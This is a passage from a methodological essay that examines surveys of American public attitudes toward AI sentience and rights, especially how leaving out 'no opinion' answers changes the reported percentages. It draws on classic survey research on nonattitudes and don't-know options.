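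Comparing two medians does not show how many individuals thought the chance was above their own threshold. Thresholds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so some people presumably wanted near certainty while others would act on a slim chance. But 67 percent is a high bar compared with how people handle other risks. A hunter who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a noise in the bushes is a hiker does not shoot. Some researchers cited by Dreksler and colleagues similarly argue that a realistic possibility of subjective experience is enough to justify precautions. Respondents may have understood "moral consideration" as a status that an AI has to earn, and might have set a lower bar for being careful with it.

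Beliefs about whether AI is sentient may change as AI takes on more human work. In 2024, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. People who believe this and then find a chatbot as helpful as a human therapist will have to conclude either that the chatbot has subjective experience or that the work doesn't require it.

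### Surveys where most people seem to believe in conscious AI

Some studies seem to have found far more belief in AI minds than AIMS did in 2023, when only 18.8 percent of its respondents said that any AI was sentient. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, studied whether people attribute "phenomenal consciousness" to AI, meaning subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites their work as evidence that most participants claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

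The answer scale probably explains much of the difference. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants rated ChatGPT on a scale taken from earlier work, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Someone who answers 10 has attributed a little consciousness to ChatGPT, but would presumably answer "no" or "not sure" in AIMS. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a US result of this kind more carefully, saying that most participants attributed "at least some form" of phenomenal consciousness to language models. People who were more familiar with AI attributed more of it.

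*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) has a clearer example. Its 123 respondents rated the likelihood that AI could experience subjective consciousness on a scale from 1 ("completely unlikely") to 5. Only 11 chose 1. The researchers counted the other 112 (more than 90 percent), including anyone who chose 2, as indicating that AI could be conscious in some way, and concluded that a majority believed in the possibility.

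The same thing could happen with AIMS data. In 2023, respondents gave current AI an average score of 36.5 out of 100 for having feelings. Someone who counted every score above zero as a belief that AI has feelings could probably report a large majority, even though respondents who said no AI was sentient outnumbered those who said some AI was by more than two to one.

Newer polls do not show a consensus either. On April 30, 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually develop consciousness. The most popular of the six answer options got only 28 percent.

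Evidence from outside the United States is scarcer. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in 2025, most of them in Europe. About half strongly rejected the idea that AI is or will become capable of thought and consciousness. About half of the public and 42 percent of practitioners strongly rejected the idea that it will need protections like human rights. The survey was in English only, and they recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. Of the public respondents, 30 percent worked in technology outside AI, and 83 percent thought that AI was having a negative effect on society. The results may therefore not represent Europeans in general.

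A US poll from June 2026 did not mention sentience. According to The Lion's *Poll* (2026), 77 percent of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, 11 percent said that advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and about 12 percent were not sure. When a question doesn't ask people to assume sentience, their answers mix beliefs about whether AI can be sentient with moral views. One voter may have chosen "tool" because they think no machine will ever feel anything, and another because they think humans should stay in charge even if machines do. Making voters choose between two extremes must also have lowered support for rights, since 26.8 percent of opinion-holders in AIMS supported legal rights for AI in 2023 even without the word "sentient" in the question.

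### Answering about something one thinks impossible

A quarter of AIMS respondents in 2024 said that AI could never be sentient. For them, the respect question is about something they believe can't exist, so it isn't obvious how they would answer it honestly.

If there are no sentient AIs, the statement that sentient AIs deserve respect would be true in standard logic, because none of them fails to deserve it. Few people reason like that when they fill in a survey. They might accept the premise for the sake of argument and agree. They might also disagree, either to protest the premise or because they are thinking of the machines they know, or choose "no opinion".

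Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their survey probably implied sentient AI was possible, and they worried that this might have affected the answers. They suggest that people who think sentient AI is impossible may support it in principle, because it is sentient, without supporting rights for AI generally. Their agreement would then be sincere, but it would not show that they support protecting any AI they expect to encounter.

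People who think sentient AI is impossible could change the result substantially, depending on how they answer. Suppose 25 of 100 respondents hold this view, and the other 75 all give an opinion, with 70 percent agreeing that sentient AI should be treated with respect. If the 25 sceptics all choose "no opinion", the published figure is 70 percent, because it covers only opinion-holders. If they all agree, it rises to 77.5 percent, and if they all disagree, it falls to 52.5 percent. Real sceptics would split between these options, so the effect should be smaller.

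An explicit "if" or "suppose" makes it easier for sceptics to set aside their doubts. Dreksler and colleagues, for example, asked what rights an AI should have if the respondent was confident that it had subjective experience. Pauketat and colleagues decided against hypotheticals in the main AIMS survey because they wanted to compare answers over many years, and people might interpret a hypothetical differently as circumstances change. This concern is reasonable, but a similar one applies to plain statements about "sentient AI", a phrase that may have suggested a film robot in 2021 and a chatbot a few years later.

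### Sentience, consciousness and subjective experience

The surveys also differ in which mental capacity they ask about. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) points out that even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Some treat "consciousness" and "sentience" as interchangeable and others do not.

Anything that feels pleasure or pain has subjective experience, so a consistent person can't think an AI is more likely to be sentient than to have subjective experience. Questions about subjective experience should therefore get at least as many positive answers as questions about sentience, but the existing surveys can't confirm this. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17 percent of respondents said that some AI is sentient, while the median respondent in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues put the chance of subjective experience at 5 percent. Both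 results could be true of the same population, because the median will be low if 17 people in 100 are convinced and most of the rest think the chance is close to zero.

"Consciousness" is the vaguest of the terms. In everyday speech it can mean being awake, being aware of oneself or being able to think, and people attribute thinking to AI much more readily than feeling. Anthis and colleagues report these average ratings from 2023, on a scale from 0 to 100:

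| Capacity | Current AI in general | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 36.5 | 31.9 |

Respondents who rated language models also gave them 41.1 for self-awareness, about 9 points more than for feelings. A respondent who takes "conscious" to mean "self-aware" is therefore likely to give a higher rating than one who takes it to mean "able to feel". Loakman and Lin appear to have combined thought and consciousness in a single statement, so someone who thinks AI can reason but will never feel anything has no good answer to choose.

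The choice of term probably also affects moral answers. The AIMS definition of sentience mentions suffering, which is an obvious reason to treat something well. Subjective experience is a broader idea, so when people in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues decided how an AI should be treated, some may have pictured one that could see and hear but never felt pain.

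## How leaving out "no opinion" changes the percentages

Pauketat and colleagues write in the summary of their 2021 report that 74.91 percent of people agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but a footnote restricts this to people "who had an opinion". An average of 17.04 percent of respondents chose "no opinion" on the report's six statements about how people should treat sentient AI. If the respect statement was typical, about 766 of the 1,232 respondents (62 percent) agreed, 256 (21 percent) disagreed and 210 (17 percent) had no opinion.

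### How the footnote dropped out of the summaries

The technical parts of the AIMS reports make clear that the percentages leave out "no opinion" answers. In 2021 the researchers repeated this rule in a note to their main table of results, and Pauketat and colleagues used the same note for the 2024 wave. The prose is less precise about whom the percentages describe. Near the end of the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues write that "three-quarters of people" agreed that sentient AI should be treated with respect, and give this as a case where people "unequivocally" included sentient AI. The text about the 2024 wave describes the share of opinion-holders who support a ban on developing sentient AI as a share of "Americans".

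In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract that "71% agree sentient AI deserve to be treated with respect". Neither the abstract nor the table with the exact result, where a column is headed "% Agree", states which respondents the percentages are based on. The discussion is the only place where they describe a figure from that table, the 37.7 percent support for legal rights, as a share "of those who expressed an opinion".

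The press release, Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, omits that some of its percentages exclude people with no opinion. One sentence combines the 20 percent of people who think some AIs are already sentient with the 69 percent who support a ban on developing sentient AI. Readers can't tell that the 20 percent is a share of everyone surveyed, while the 69 percent is a share of only those who gave an opinion. Pauketat and colleagues then reused the press release's wording about respect in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

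The researchers disclosed their rule from the start and published their data, so they don't appear to have been trying to mislead anyone. But a journalist working from the press release would naturally write that 71 percent of Americans think sentient AI deserves respect. If about as many people had no opinion in 2023 as in 2021, the share of all respondents who agreed was closer to 59 percent.

### From opinion-holders to everyone

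The conversion is simple. Let *p* be the share of opinion-holders who agree and *n* the share of all respondents who have no opinion. Opinion-holders make up 1 − *n* of the sample, so the share of everyone who agrees is

*p*(1 − *n*)

This is also the lowest that agreement could have been if everyone had been forced to choose a side, because it is what would happen if all the undecided people disagreed. If they all agreed instead, the share would be

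*p*(1 − *n*) + *n*

For the respect question in 2021, the lower figure is 0.7491 × (1 − 0.1704), or 62.1 percent, and the upper figure is 79.2 percent.

*Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) gives the actual rates for four statements, which the table below uses. For the statements on respect and the moral circle, the table uses the average of 17.04 percent, which only approximates the rate for each statement.

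| Statement, 2021 | Agreed, of opinion-holders | No opinion | Agreed, of everyone | If all the undecided had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 74.9% | 17.0% (average) | 62.1% | 79.2% |
| AI may be harmful to future generations | 69.2% | 9.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| There should be a global ban on developing AI sentience | 57.7% | 16.9% | 48.0% | 64.8% |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle | 48.3% | 17.0% (average) | 40.0% | 57.1% |
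| Sentient AI should have legal rights | 37.2% | 14.5% | 31.8% | 46.3% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 30.3% | 11.9% | 26.7% | 38.6% |

A majority supports treating sentient AI with respect, and only a minority supports giving it legal rights, however the undecided are counted. Including sentient AI in the moral circle would have majority support only if at least about 59 percent of the undecided favored it, compared with 48 percent of those who gave an opinion.

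Leaving out "no opinion" changes the character of the result most for the ban on developing AI sentience, because it turns a plurality into a clear majority. Among all respondents, 48 percent supported the ban and about 35 percent opposed it. Among those who gave an opinion, support was 57.7 percent. Supporters of a ban could correctly point out that only one in eight of the undecided would have to lean their way to produce a majority of all respondents.

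The average no-opinion rate can also differ from the rate for a single statement. On the nine statements about supporting sentient AI's interests, an average of 18.29 percent had no opinion. Using that average for legal rights would give a range of 30 to 49 percent, while the actual rate gives 32 to 46. For respect, the error is probably small. The 17.04 percent average covers six statements, including the one about AI welfare as a social issue. Only 11.87 percent had no opinion on that one, so the other five must have averaged about 18 percent. At that rate, the share of everyone who agreed about respect would be 61 percent instead of 62.

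People who quote 74.91 percent as a figure for all adults are in effect assuming that the undecided would split as everyone else did. If a share *q* of the undecided would agree when pressed, total agreement is *p*(1 − *n*) + *qn*, which equals *p* only if *q* equals *p*. If the undecided split evenly, agreement about respect would be 71 percent.

The margin of error does not include the uncertainty from undecided answers. It spans about 6 points, while the undecided answers leave a range of 17 points on the respect question. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens that range to roughly 59 to 82 percent. Surveying a million people would nearly eliminate sampling error, but if 17 percent of them had no opinion, the range would still be 17 points wide.

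Not every point in the range is equally likely, since undecided respondents are unlikely to all choose the same answer. The range is most useful when a conclusion holds across all of it, as it does for respect and legal rights, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on how the undecided would have answered.

### When a majority is no longer a majority

A majority of opinion-holders is also a majority of everyone if *p*(1 − *n*) is more than one half. Rearranging gives the highest no-opinion rate that a majority can survive:

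1 − 0.5 ÷ *p*

The majority in favor of treating sentient AI with respect would have disappeared if 33 percent of all respondents had chosen "no opinion" in 2021, or 30 percent in 2023. This is very unlikely, because the "no opinion" rate on this statement would need to have been nearly double the 2021 average.

Smaller majorities are much more fragile. These are the limits for some of the 2023 results reported by Anthis and colleagues:

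| Statement, 2023 | Agreed, of opinion-holders | Highest no-opinion rate a majority can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing sentient AI is wrong | 76.4% | 34.6% |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 71.1% | 29.7% |
| Safeguards should protect sentient AI in scientific research | 65.2% | 23.3% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AI | 57.5% | 13.0% |
| The respondent supports campaigns against its exploitation | 55.8% | 10.4% |
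| Governments and companies should fund research that protects it | 52.0% | 3.8% |

The last four statements belong to the group for which an average of 18.29 percent of respondents had no opinion in 2021. At that rate, 53 percent of all respondents would support research safeguards, still a majority, but support would drop to 47 percent for welfare standards, 46 percent for campaigns and 42 percent for research funding. People may have been a little less undecided in 2023, but support for welfare standards would fall just below half even if only 14 percent had no opinion.

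It is also unclear whether most respondents thought AI in general deserves respect. In the 2023 supplement, which left out the word "sentient", 55.7 percent of respondents with an opinion agreed that it does. They are a majority of all respondents only if fewer than 10.2 percent had no opinion. On three policy proposals in the same survey, between 9 and 12 percent had no opinion.

Anthis and colleagues include a chart that shows "no opinion" as a separate band for proposals such as these. In the main 2023 survey, 53 percent of respondents agreed to some degree with a ban on AI sentience, 34 percent disagreed and 13 percent had no opinion. The published result of 61.5 percent leaves out the last group and, apart from rounding, is 53 as a share of the remaining 87. Even when those with no opinion are counted, a narrow majority of respondents supported the ban.

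### Predictions made for a different base

AIMS is of interest partly because it found the public more sympathetic to AI than the researchers and outside forecasters had predicted. In March 2022, before the Sentience Institute released the data, Pauketat asked users of Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and see how accurate they were, to predict "what percentage of U.S. adults agreed" with each of four statements. That wording did not mention leaving anyone out, but Pauketat compared the forecasts with percentages of only the people who gave an opinion.

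For most of the statements, leaving out "no opinion" hardly affects the comparison with the forecasts, which were far too low either way. The median forecast for legal rights was 14.8 percent, compared with 37.2 percent of respondents with an opinion and 31.8 percent of all respondents. For the ban on AI sentience, it was 24.4 percent, about half the actual figure even when all respondents are counted. Forecasters expected only 3.7 percent to call AI welfare one of the most important social issues, but 26.7 percent of all respondents did.

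The median forecast for how many U.S. adults would agree that AI may harm future generations was 65.7 percent. Whether that was too low or too high depends on whether "no opinion" answers are counted. Among people who gave an opinion, 69.2 percent agreed, and Pauketat lists the forecast as an underestimate. Among all respondents, 62.6 percent agreed, so a forecaster who took "U.S. adults" to include people with no opinion would have been slightly too high.

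### Counting the undecided as neutral

In their indices, Pauketat and colleagues keep the undecided and count them as 4 on the scale from 1 to 7.

The 2023 answers on the ban show what this does to an average. Of every 100 respondents, 20 strongly agreed, 17 agreed, 16 somewhat agreed, 13 had no opinion, 15 somewhat disagreed, 10 disagreed and 9 strongly disagreed. Their average is

(20 × 7 + 17 × 6 + 16 × 5 + 13 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 9 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.48

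Without the 13 undecided people, the total is 396 and the average is 396 ÷ 87, or 4.55. The difference is tiny here, but it follows a rule. If *m* is the average among opinion-holders, the average with the undecided included is

4 + (1 − *n*)(*m* − 4)

Counting undecided people as neutral therefore reduces the average's distance from 4 by the same percentage as the share of people with no opinion.

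This matters most when researchers compare familiar subjects with less familiar ones. In 2021, only 3.98 percent had no opinion on the statements about animals, and 5.18 percent on those about the environment. If people with an opinion gave both animals and sentient AI an average of 6, counting the undecided as 4 would lower the score for animals to 5.92 and the score for AI, with 17 percent undecided, to 5.66. AI would seem to matter less to people just because fewer of them had a view on it. On the moral circle, people with an opinion were almost evenly split over AI, so their average was probably already near 4 and the recoding can't have moved it much.

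Pauketat and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. Dropping people with no opinion makes the sample smaller and the results less reliable, and it can bias the results if those people differ systematically from everyone else.

An index that combines several statements could lose many respondents. Suppose 18.29 percent of people have no opinion on each of nine statements, and the researchers drop anyone who has no opinion on even one. If the same people are undecided every time, the researchers keep 82 percent of the sample. If undecided answers are spread randomly across people, they keep only 16 percent (0.8171 to the ninth power). The actual share would be somewhere in between. The researchers could avoid much of this loss by averaging whichever statements each person answered, but then different people's scores would be based on different statements.

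The researchers' argument about bias is good, and it applies equally to their percentages. If undecided people may differ from the rest, leaving them out can distort the 74.91 percent figure too. They leave undecided people out of the percentages for single statements but include them in the indices. Each choice is defensible, but the percentages and the averages describe different groups of people.

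The main objection to using the midpoint is that having no opinion differs from having a neutral one. Someone who has weighed the case for AI rights and finds it evenly balanced belongs at 4, but someone who thinks the question makes no sense doesn't belong anywhere on the scale. The recoding also puts "somewhat disagree" and "somewhat agree" two points apart, while all other neighbouring degrees of agreement are one point apart. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that treating "no opinion" as neutral was their decision, and that it assumes equal intervals on either side of the midpoint.

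### Predicting the missing answers, or reporting them

Another approach is to estimate how the undecided would have answered. A researcher could base the estimate on the answers of people who gave an opinion and share characteristics such as age and education, or on each undecided person's answers to related statements. If someone had no opinion on respect but strongly agreed that torturing and damaging sentient AI are wrong, a statistical model would probably predict that they would also agree that sentient AI should be treated with respect.

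Predicting undecided people's answers from those of similar respondents uses more information than dropping them or giving all of them a 4. It also keeps the whole sample, and analysts can include the uncertainty of the predictions in the margin of error. But it only works if undecided people resemble the opinion-holders who look similar in the data. If many chose "no opinion" because they think sentient AI is impossible, matching them with people of the same age and education who think it is possible would give the wrong answer, and the error would not be visible in the result. It is also odd to count predicted views as public opinion when the people concerned said they had no opinion.

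The simplest alternative is to report all three groups: "Sixty-two percent agreed, 21 percent disagreed and 17 percent had no opinion." This requires no assumptions about the undecided and lets readers calculate whichever percentage they want. The AIMS researchers already do this for factual questions.

Reporting three numbers has some drawbacks. They are harder to remember than one, and they can't be averaged into an index. Newspapers may also report only that 62 percent agreed, which can mislead in the other direction because readers may assume that the remaining 38 percent disagreed, nearly twice the true figure.

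A researcher who wants to know whether opinion leans for or against treating sentient AI with respect can reasonably leave out the undecided. Election results similarly leave out people who stayed home, because the aim is to find out which side won among those who voted, though election reports usually give the turnout as well. Leaving out the undecided also makes AIMS easier to compare with surveys in which everyone had to take a side. But a percentage based only on people with an opinion is the wrong figure for a claim about how many Americans hold a view.

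### One question, three percentages

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gives the full breakdown of how 341 members of the public responded to its own, more demanding statement on respect, which was about an AI with subjective experience.

| Such an AI should "be respected and treated the same as other people" | Public |
|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 24.3% |
| Somewhat agree | 24.9% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 16.1% |
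| Somewhat disagree | 13.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 18.8% |
| I don't know | 2.1% |

Of all respondents, 49.3 percent agreed and 32.6 percent disagreed. Leaving out only the people who answered "I don't know" raises agreement to 50.3 percent. Leaving out those who chose the midpoint as well, so that only people who took a side remain, raises it to 60.2 percent. A headline based on this table could therefore say that slightly less than half, slightly more than half or six in ten members of the public agree.

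The contrast is even sharper among the AI researchers in the same survey. Only 43 percent of them agreed, but 54 percent of those who took a side did. Their average was 0.02 on a scale from −2 to 2, almost exactly neutral, because more of them strongly disagreed than strongly agreed. All three figures are correct, but a reader could take the first as opposition, the second as support and the third as indifference.

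The same calculation for some of the public's other answers gives these results:

| An AI with subjective experience should… | Agreed, of everyone | Without "I don't know" | Of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Have "computing rights" | 49% | 53% | 63% |
| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 50% | 60% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 51% | 63% |
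| Have its welfare protected by society for its own sake | 43% | 45% | 57% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 37% | 43% |
| Have the autonomy to act freely | 33% | 34% | 39% |

Leaving out "no opinion" can even change which position comes out ahead. Respect is slightly ahead of legal protection among all respondents but slightly behind among those who took a side, because fewer people were undecided about respect. Both differences are within the margin of error, so neither is a sound basis for ranking the two.

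Counting only people who took a side also makes this survey easier to compare with AIMS. It reduces the 22-point gap on respect to 11 points, so about half of the gap may not come from the demand for equal treatment or from any real difference in attitudes.

On welfare, the disagreement between the surveys almost disappears when undecided respondents are left out. AIMS, which already excludes them, found 57.5 percent support for welfare standards. Dreksler and colleagues found that 43 percent thought society should protect the welfare of an AI with subjective experience, which rises to 57.3 percent when calculated the same way. The match is this close partly by luck, since the statements and samples differ. On legal protection, the same calculation moves the surveys further apart. Among Dreksler and colleagues' respondents who took a side, 63 percent favoured protection from harm and mistreatment,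 while 37.7 percent of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported legal rights.

These conversions treat the midpoint as "no opinion", which is only roughly right. AIMS had no neutral option, so some people who would have chosen one must have picked a side instead. The 60 percent is the best figure to compare with AIMS, but the 49 percent, shown with the other answers, better describes what the public said.

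### What counts as agreeing

The percentages also depend on what counts as agreement. The AIMS figures include people who only "somewhat agree". Before collecting the 2021 data, four of the researchers predicted the level of agreement with each statement. According to Pauketat and colleagues, two of them counted "somewhat agree" as agreement, while the other two counted only "agree" and "strongly agree". Their report compares the results with the predictions of the first two.

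The chart by Anthis and colleagues shows that 53 percent of people supported a ban on AI sentience in 2023, including 16 percent who somewhat agreed. Without those who somewhat agreed, support falls to 37 percent of everyone, or 43 percent of people with an opinion. The chart covers five proposed bans and a proposal for government regulation to slow down AI development. If we leave out people who somewhat agreed, support for each ban drops to about half of those with an opinion or less, while regulation keeps a 51 percent majority. On each of the six proposals, 26 to 30 percent of the people who agreed did so only somewhat.

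If the proportion was similar for the respect question, the 71.1 percent would fall to between 50 and 53 percent of opinion-holders. This is only a rough estimate, since people may feel more strongly about a simple moral statement than about a global ban, or they may agree with it more casually because agreeing commits them to so little.

Mild agreement was even more common on the statement Dreksler and colleagues used, where it made up half of all agreement. 24 percent of the public strongly agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be respected and treated the same as other people. The answers of these 341 people can produce figures from 24 to 60 percent, depending on whether mild agreement counts and whether people with no opinion are included.

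The stricter definition removes people who somewhat agree from the supporters but keeps them in the base, which treats them the same as opponents even though they chose to agree. A fairer way to look only at firm views is to leave out mild answers on both sides. For the ban on AI sentience, that leaves 37 percent in favour and 19 percent against. Supporters then make up 66 percent of those with firm views, more than the published 61.5 percent.

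## What undecided answers mean

Someone who chooses "no opinion" on whether sentient AI deserves respect may never have thought about it, or may see good arguments on both sides. Others may be so sure no machine will ever feel anything that the question seems pointless, and some just want to finish the survey. AIMS records the same answer for all of them, but each reason should be counted differently.

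| Reason for choosing "no opinion" | Sensible way to count it | Result for respect, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no view | Report it as a separate answer | 62% agree, 21% disagree, 17% have no opinion |
| Has mixed views | Split it evenly between the two sides | 71% agree |
| Rejects the idea of sentient AI | Leave it out | 75% agree |
| Has a view but skips the effort | Estimate the view from similar people's answers | About 75% agree, if they resemble the rest |

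These results assume that 17 percent had no opinion about respect, the average for statements of this type.

Excluding respondents who reject the premise makes sense only if the aim is to learn what people think a sentient AI would be owed. If the aim is to predict support for a law protecting AI, those respondents should be counted, because they would presumably oppose it.

Mixed views may be normal. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, Berinsky (1999) summarises Stanley Feldman and John Zaller's theory that most people have several, often inconsistent, attitudes on an issue rather than a single true one, and construct an answer from them when asked. On this theory, a person who somewhat agrees that sentient AI should be treated with respect and a person with no opinion may differ mainly in what happened to come to mind.

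### More undecided about AI than about animals

In 2021, about 17 percent of AIMS respondents had no opinion on the typical statement about the treatment of sentient AI, compared with 4 percent on animals and 5 percent on the environment. The same people responded to all of these statements using the same answer options, so the comparison helps narrow down why more of them had no opinion on AI.

Laziness alone can't explain the gap. Someone who clicks "no opinion" to save effort has the same reason to do so for statements about animals, and Pauketat and colleagues put those statements later in the survey, when people were probably more tired. A general lack of effort might therefore account for 4 or 5 of the 17 points. It could account for more if, as seems likely, people are lazier about hard questions.

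Confusing terminology doesn't explain many of the undecided answers either. The survey never defined "moral circle", but it used the term for animals too. On average, 4 percent had no opinion on the two statements about animals, so at most 8 percent had no opinion on whether animals belong in the moral circle.

The subject seems to matter more. On three statements about whether AI may be harmful, none of which mentioned sentience, an average of 10.78 percent had no opinion. On the five statements about how to treat "sentient robots/AIs", the average was about 18 percent. As a rough guess, the unfamiliarity of AI adds about 7 points to the rate for animals, and sentience adds another 7. The pattern isn't perfect, since only 14.5 percent had no opinion on legal rights for sentient AI.

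Some of the extra indecision about sentient AI must come from people who think it is impossible, because Pauketat and colleagues offered "no opinion" partly for them. But many of these people didn't choose that answer. In 2023, 23.8 percent of respondents said that AI could never be sentient. If about 17 percent had no opinion that year too, then at least about 7 percent of all respondents ruled out sentient AI and still took a side on how to treat it. That is about three in ten of the sceptics, and the true share is probably much higher, since some of the undecided surely had other reasons for choosing "no opinion".

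### Opinions that change at random

People who do give an opinion may not have had one before the survey. The classic evidence comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), in which the political scientist Philip Converse analysed repeated interviews with the same Americans. They answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had flipped a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse estimated from votes on comparable bills that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent.

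People could have been changing their minds for good reasons. If people change their views gradually, their most recent answer should predict their next one better than an older answer does. Converse found that answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third just as accurately as answers from the second did.

To explain this, Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a firm opinion and never change it, while everyone else answers at random each time. The time between interviews therefore makes no difference. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. It fitted answers to the other questions slightly less well, which Converse put down to a small number of people who really had changed their minds.

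The model also gives a rough estimate of how many people have real opinions. If a share *s* of the public is perfectly stable and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

For this to equal 13 in 20, *s* must be 0.3. So on a typical question, about 30 percent had a real opinion and 70 percent were guessing. Converse calls the people with real opinions on a subject its "issue public". For the question about government and business, he put the issue public at less than 20 percent of the electorate.

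The obvious objection is that the questions were bad. If people can't tell what a question means, their answers will vary even if their views don't. Converse replied that the same questions worked well for some people. In the interviews, he found that respondents who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers on it. This is a good reply, although people who care about a subject are also better at making sense of a badly worded question about it.

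Converse would probably expect many nonattitudes about sentient AI. Answers in his data were most stable when questions concerned jobs or a visible group of people, and least stable when they concerned something abstract and remote. Animals are a highly visible group, but there is no AI that everyone accepts is sentient. Fernandez and colleagues also note that AI and consciousness are both technical subjects, and that few people have the specialised knowledge to understand how they relate.

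Random answers can't produce a large majority, however, because people who answer at random disagree about half the time. In 2021, only 25 percent of respondents with an opinion disagreed with treating sentient AI with respect. At most half of those with an opinion can therefore have answered at random, and only if everyone else agreed. Random answers would also make support look weaker than it is. If 30 percent of those with an opinion had answered at random, 86 percent of the rest must have agreed to produce the published 74.91 percent.

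The result for the moral circle is much less secure. In 2021, 48.25 percent of people with an opinion wanted to include sentient AI. That could mean that the public was deeply divided over the question, or that people didn't know what "moral circle" means.

### A law that didn't exist

Guesses don't have to split evenly, though. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. According to the University of Cincinnati's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019), a third of respondents gave a firm opinion anyway, and Bishop called their answers "pseudo-opinions".

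According to HuffPost, the explanation that came out of these experiments is that some people feel pressure to answer any question, so they form an opinion on the spot, using its wording as clues. In the AIMS statement about respect, "deserve" and "respect" both sound like things a decent person would support, and the definition of sentience mentions suffering. These clues could easily lead someone with no view to lean towards agreeing, especially if they also tend to agree with statements in general. If so, answers from people without real opinions would push agreement up instead of towards 50 percent.

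In one experiment, Bishop and his colleagues let people say that they hadn't thought much about the issue, and the share with an opinion on the fictitious act dropped from 24 to 4 percent. AIMS always offered "no opinion", which probably screened out many pseudo-opinions. It may have screened out fewer than Bishop's option did, because it is easier to admit that you haven't thought about something than that you have no opinion on a moral question.

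### Does the option remove empty answers or real ones?

A survey that offers a "no opinion" option could also miss real views, if people who hold them choose that option to avoid thinking. Survey researchers have argued about this for decades. In the late 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found many "floaters", people who say "don't know" if the survey offers that answer and otherwise pick a side. They admitted that they didn't understand these people well.

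In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued that offering a "don't know" option mostly does harm. They found that in face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990, the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. They attributed this to satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer instead of working out the best one. Many polling organisations now leave the option out.

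Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice in an online experiment with 4,810 US adults from Prolific. They asked everyone eight questions about policies such as the minimum wage, abortion and the estate tax, and gave a randomly chosen half the option to answer "don't know". Both groups could skip any question.

The group without a "no opinion" option skipped a question only 10 times in 19,240 answers, while the group with the option declined to give an opinion 2,868 times, or about 15 percent of the time. The rate was 38.5 percent for the estate tax, 20 percent for capital gains tax, and between about 6 and 13 percent for the other topics. By this measure, the treatment of sentient AI, at 17 percent, is almost as obscure to Americans as capital gains tax.

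Average support for the policies fell from 67.3 to 58.8 percent of all respondents when people could answer "don't know". On the estate tax question, the majority for repeal disappeared, and "don't know" became the most common answer.

The experiment also tested the two explanations against each other. If the option mainly removes empty answers, the people who still give an opinion should be surer of it. They were, slightly on most questions and considerably on the estate tax. The balance between support and opposition shouldn't change if the option mainly lets people with real views skip the work of answering, and it mostly didn't. Averaged over the eight questions, it shifted by only about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance.

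The balance did change on some questions for the people who knew least about politics, the 18 percent who got at most one of five factual questions right. Without a "don't know" option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. When they had the option, 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, as we would expect if many had been guessing. The option also moved their balance on abortion by 7 points, but on vaccine mandates, border security and capital gains tax, the balance didn't move as it would if many had been guessing.

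Krosnick and his critics therefore both seem partly right. For AIMS, this suggests that forcing everyone to take a side would greatly reduce the number of undecided answers but might shift the split between agreement and disagreement by only a few points. This gives some support for quoting the figure for opinion-holders. It gives less support for comparing groups, such as people with and without a degree, because the less informed group may contain more people who guess.

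Elkjær and Wlezien also asked some questions a second time, switching which respondents could say "don't know". One annoyed respondent wrote to them about the estate tax, saying that a second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

Asking people how sure they are would help identify guesses, but not perfectly. Even on the estate tax, 79 percent of the people who took a side said they were fairly or extremely sure. The AIMS scale doesn't measure certainty, and someone who strongly agrees may have thought about the question less than someone who somewhat agrees.

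### The people who don't answer

Leaving out the undecided doesn't distort the findings if they would have answered like everyone else. Berinsky studied a case where they apparently wouldn't have. In a 1992 national survey, interviewers first asked people if they had an opinion on whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children go to the same schools, and 35.3 percent declined to give one. Berinsky suspected that some of these people opposed integration but didn't want to look racist to an interviewer.

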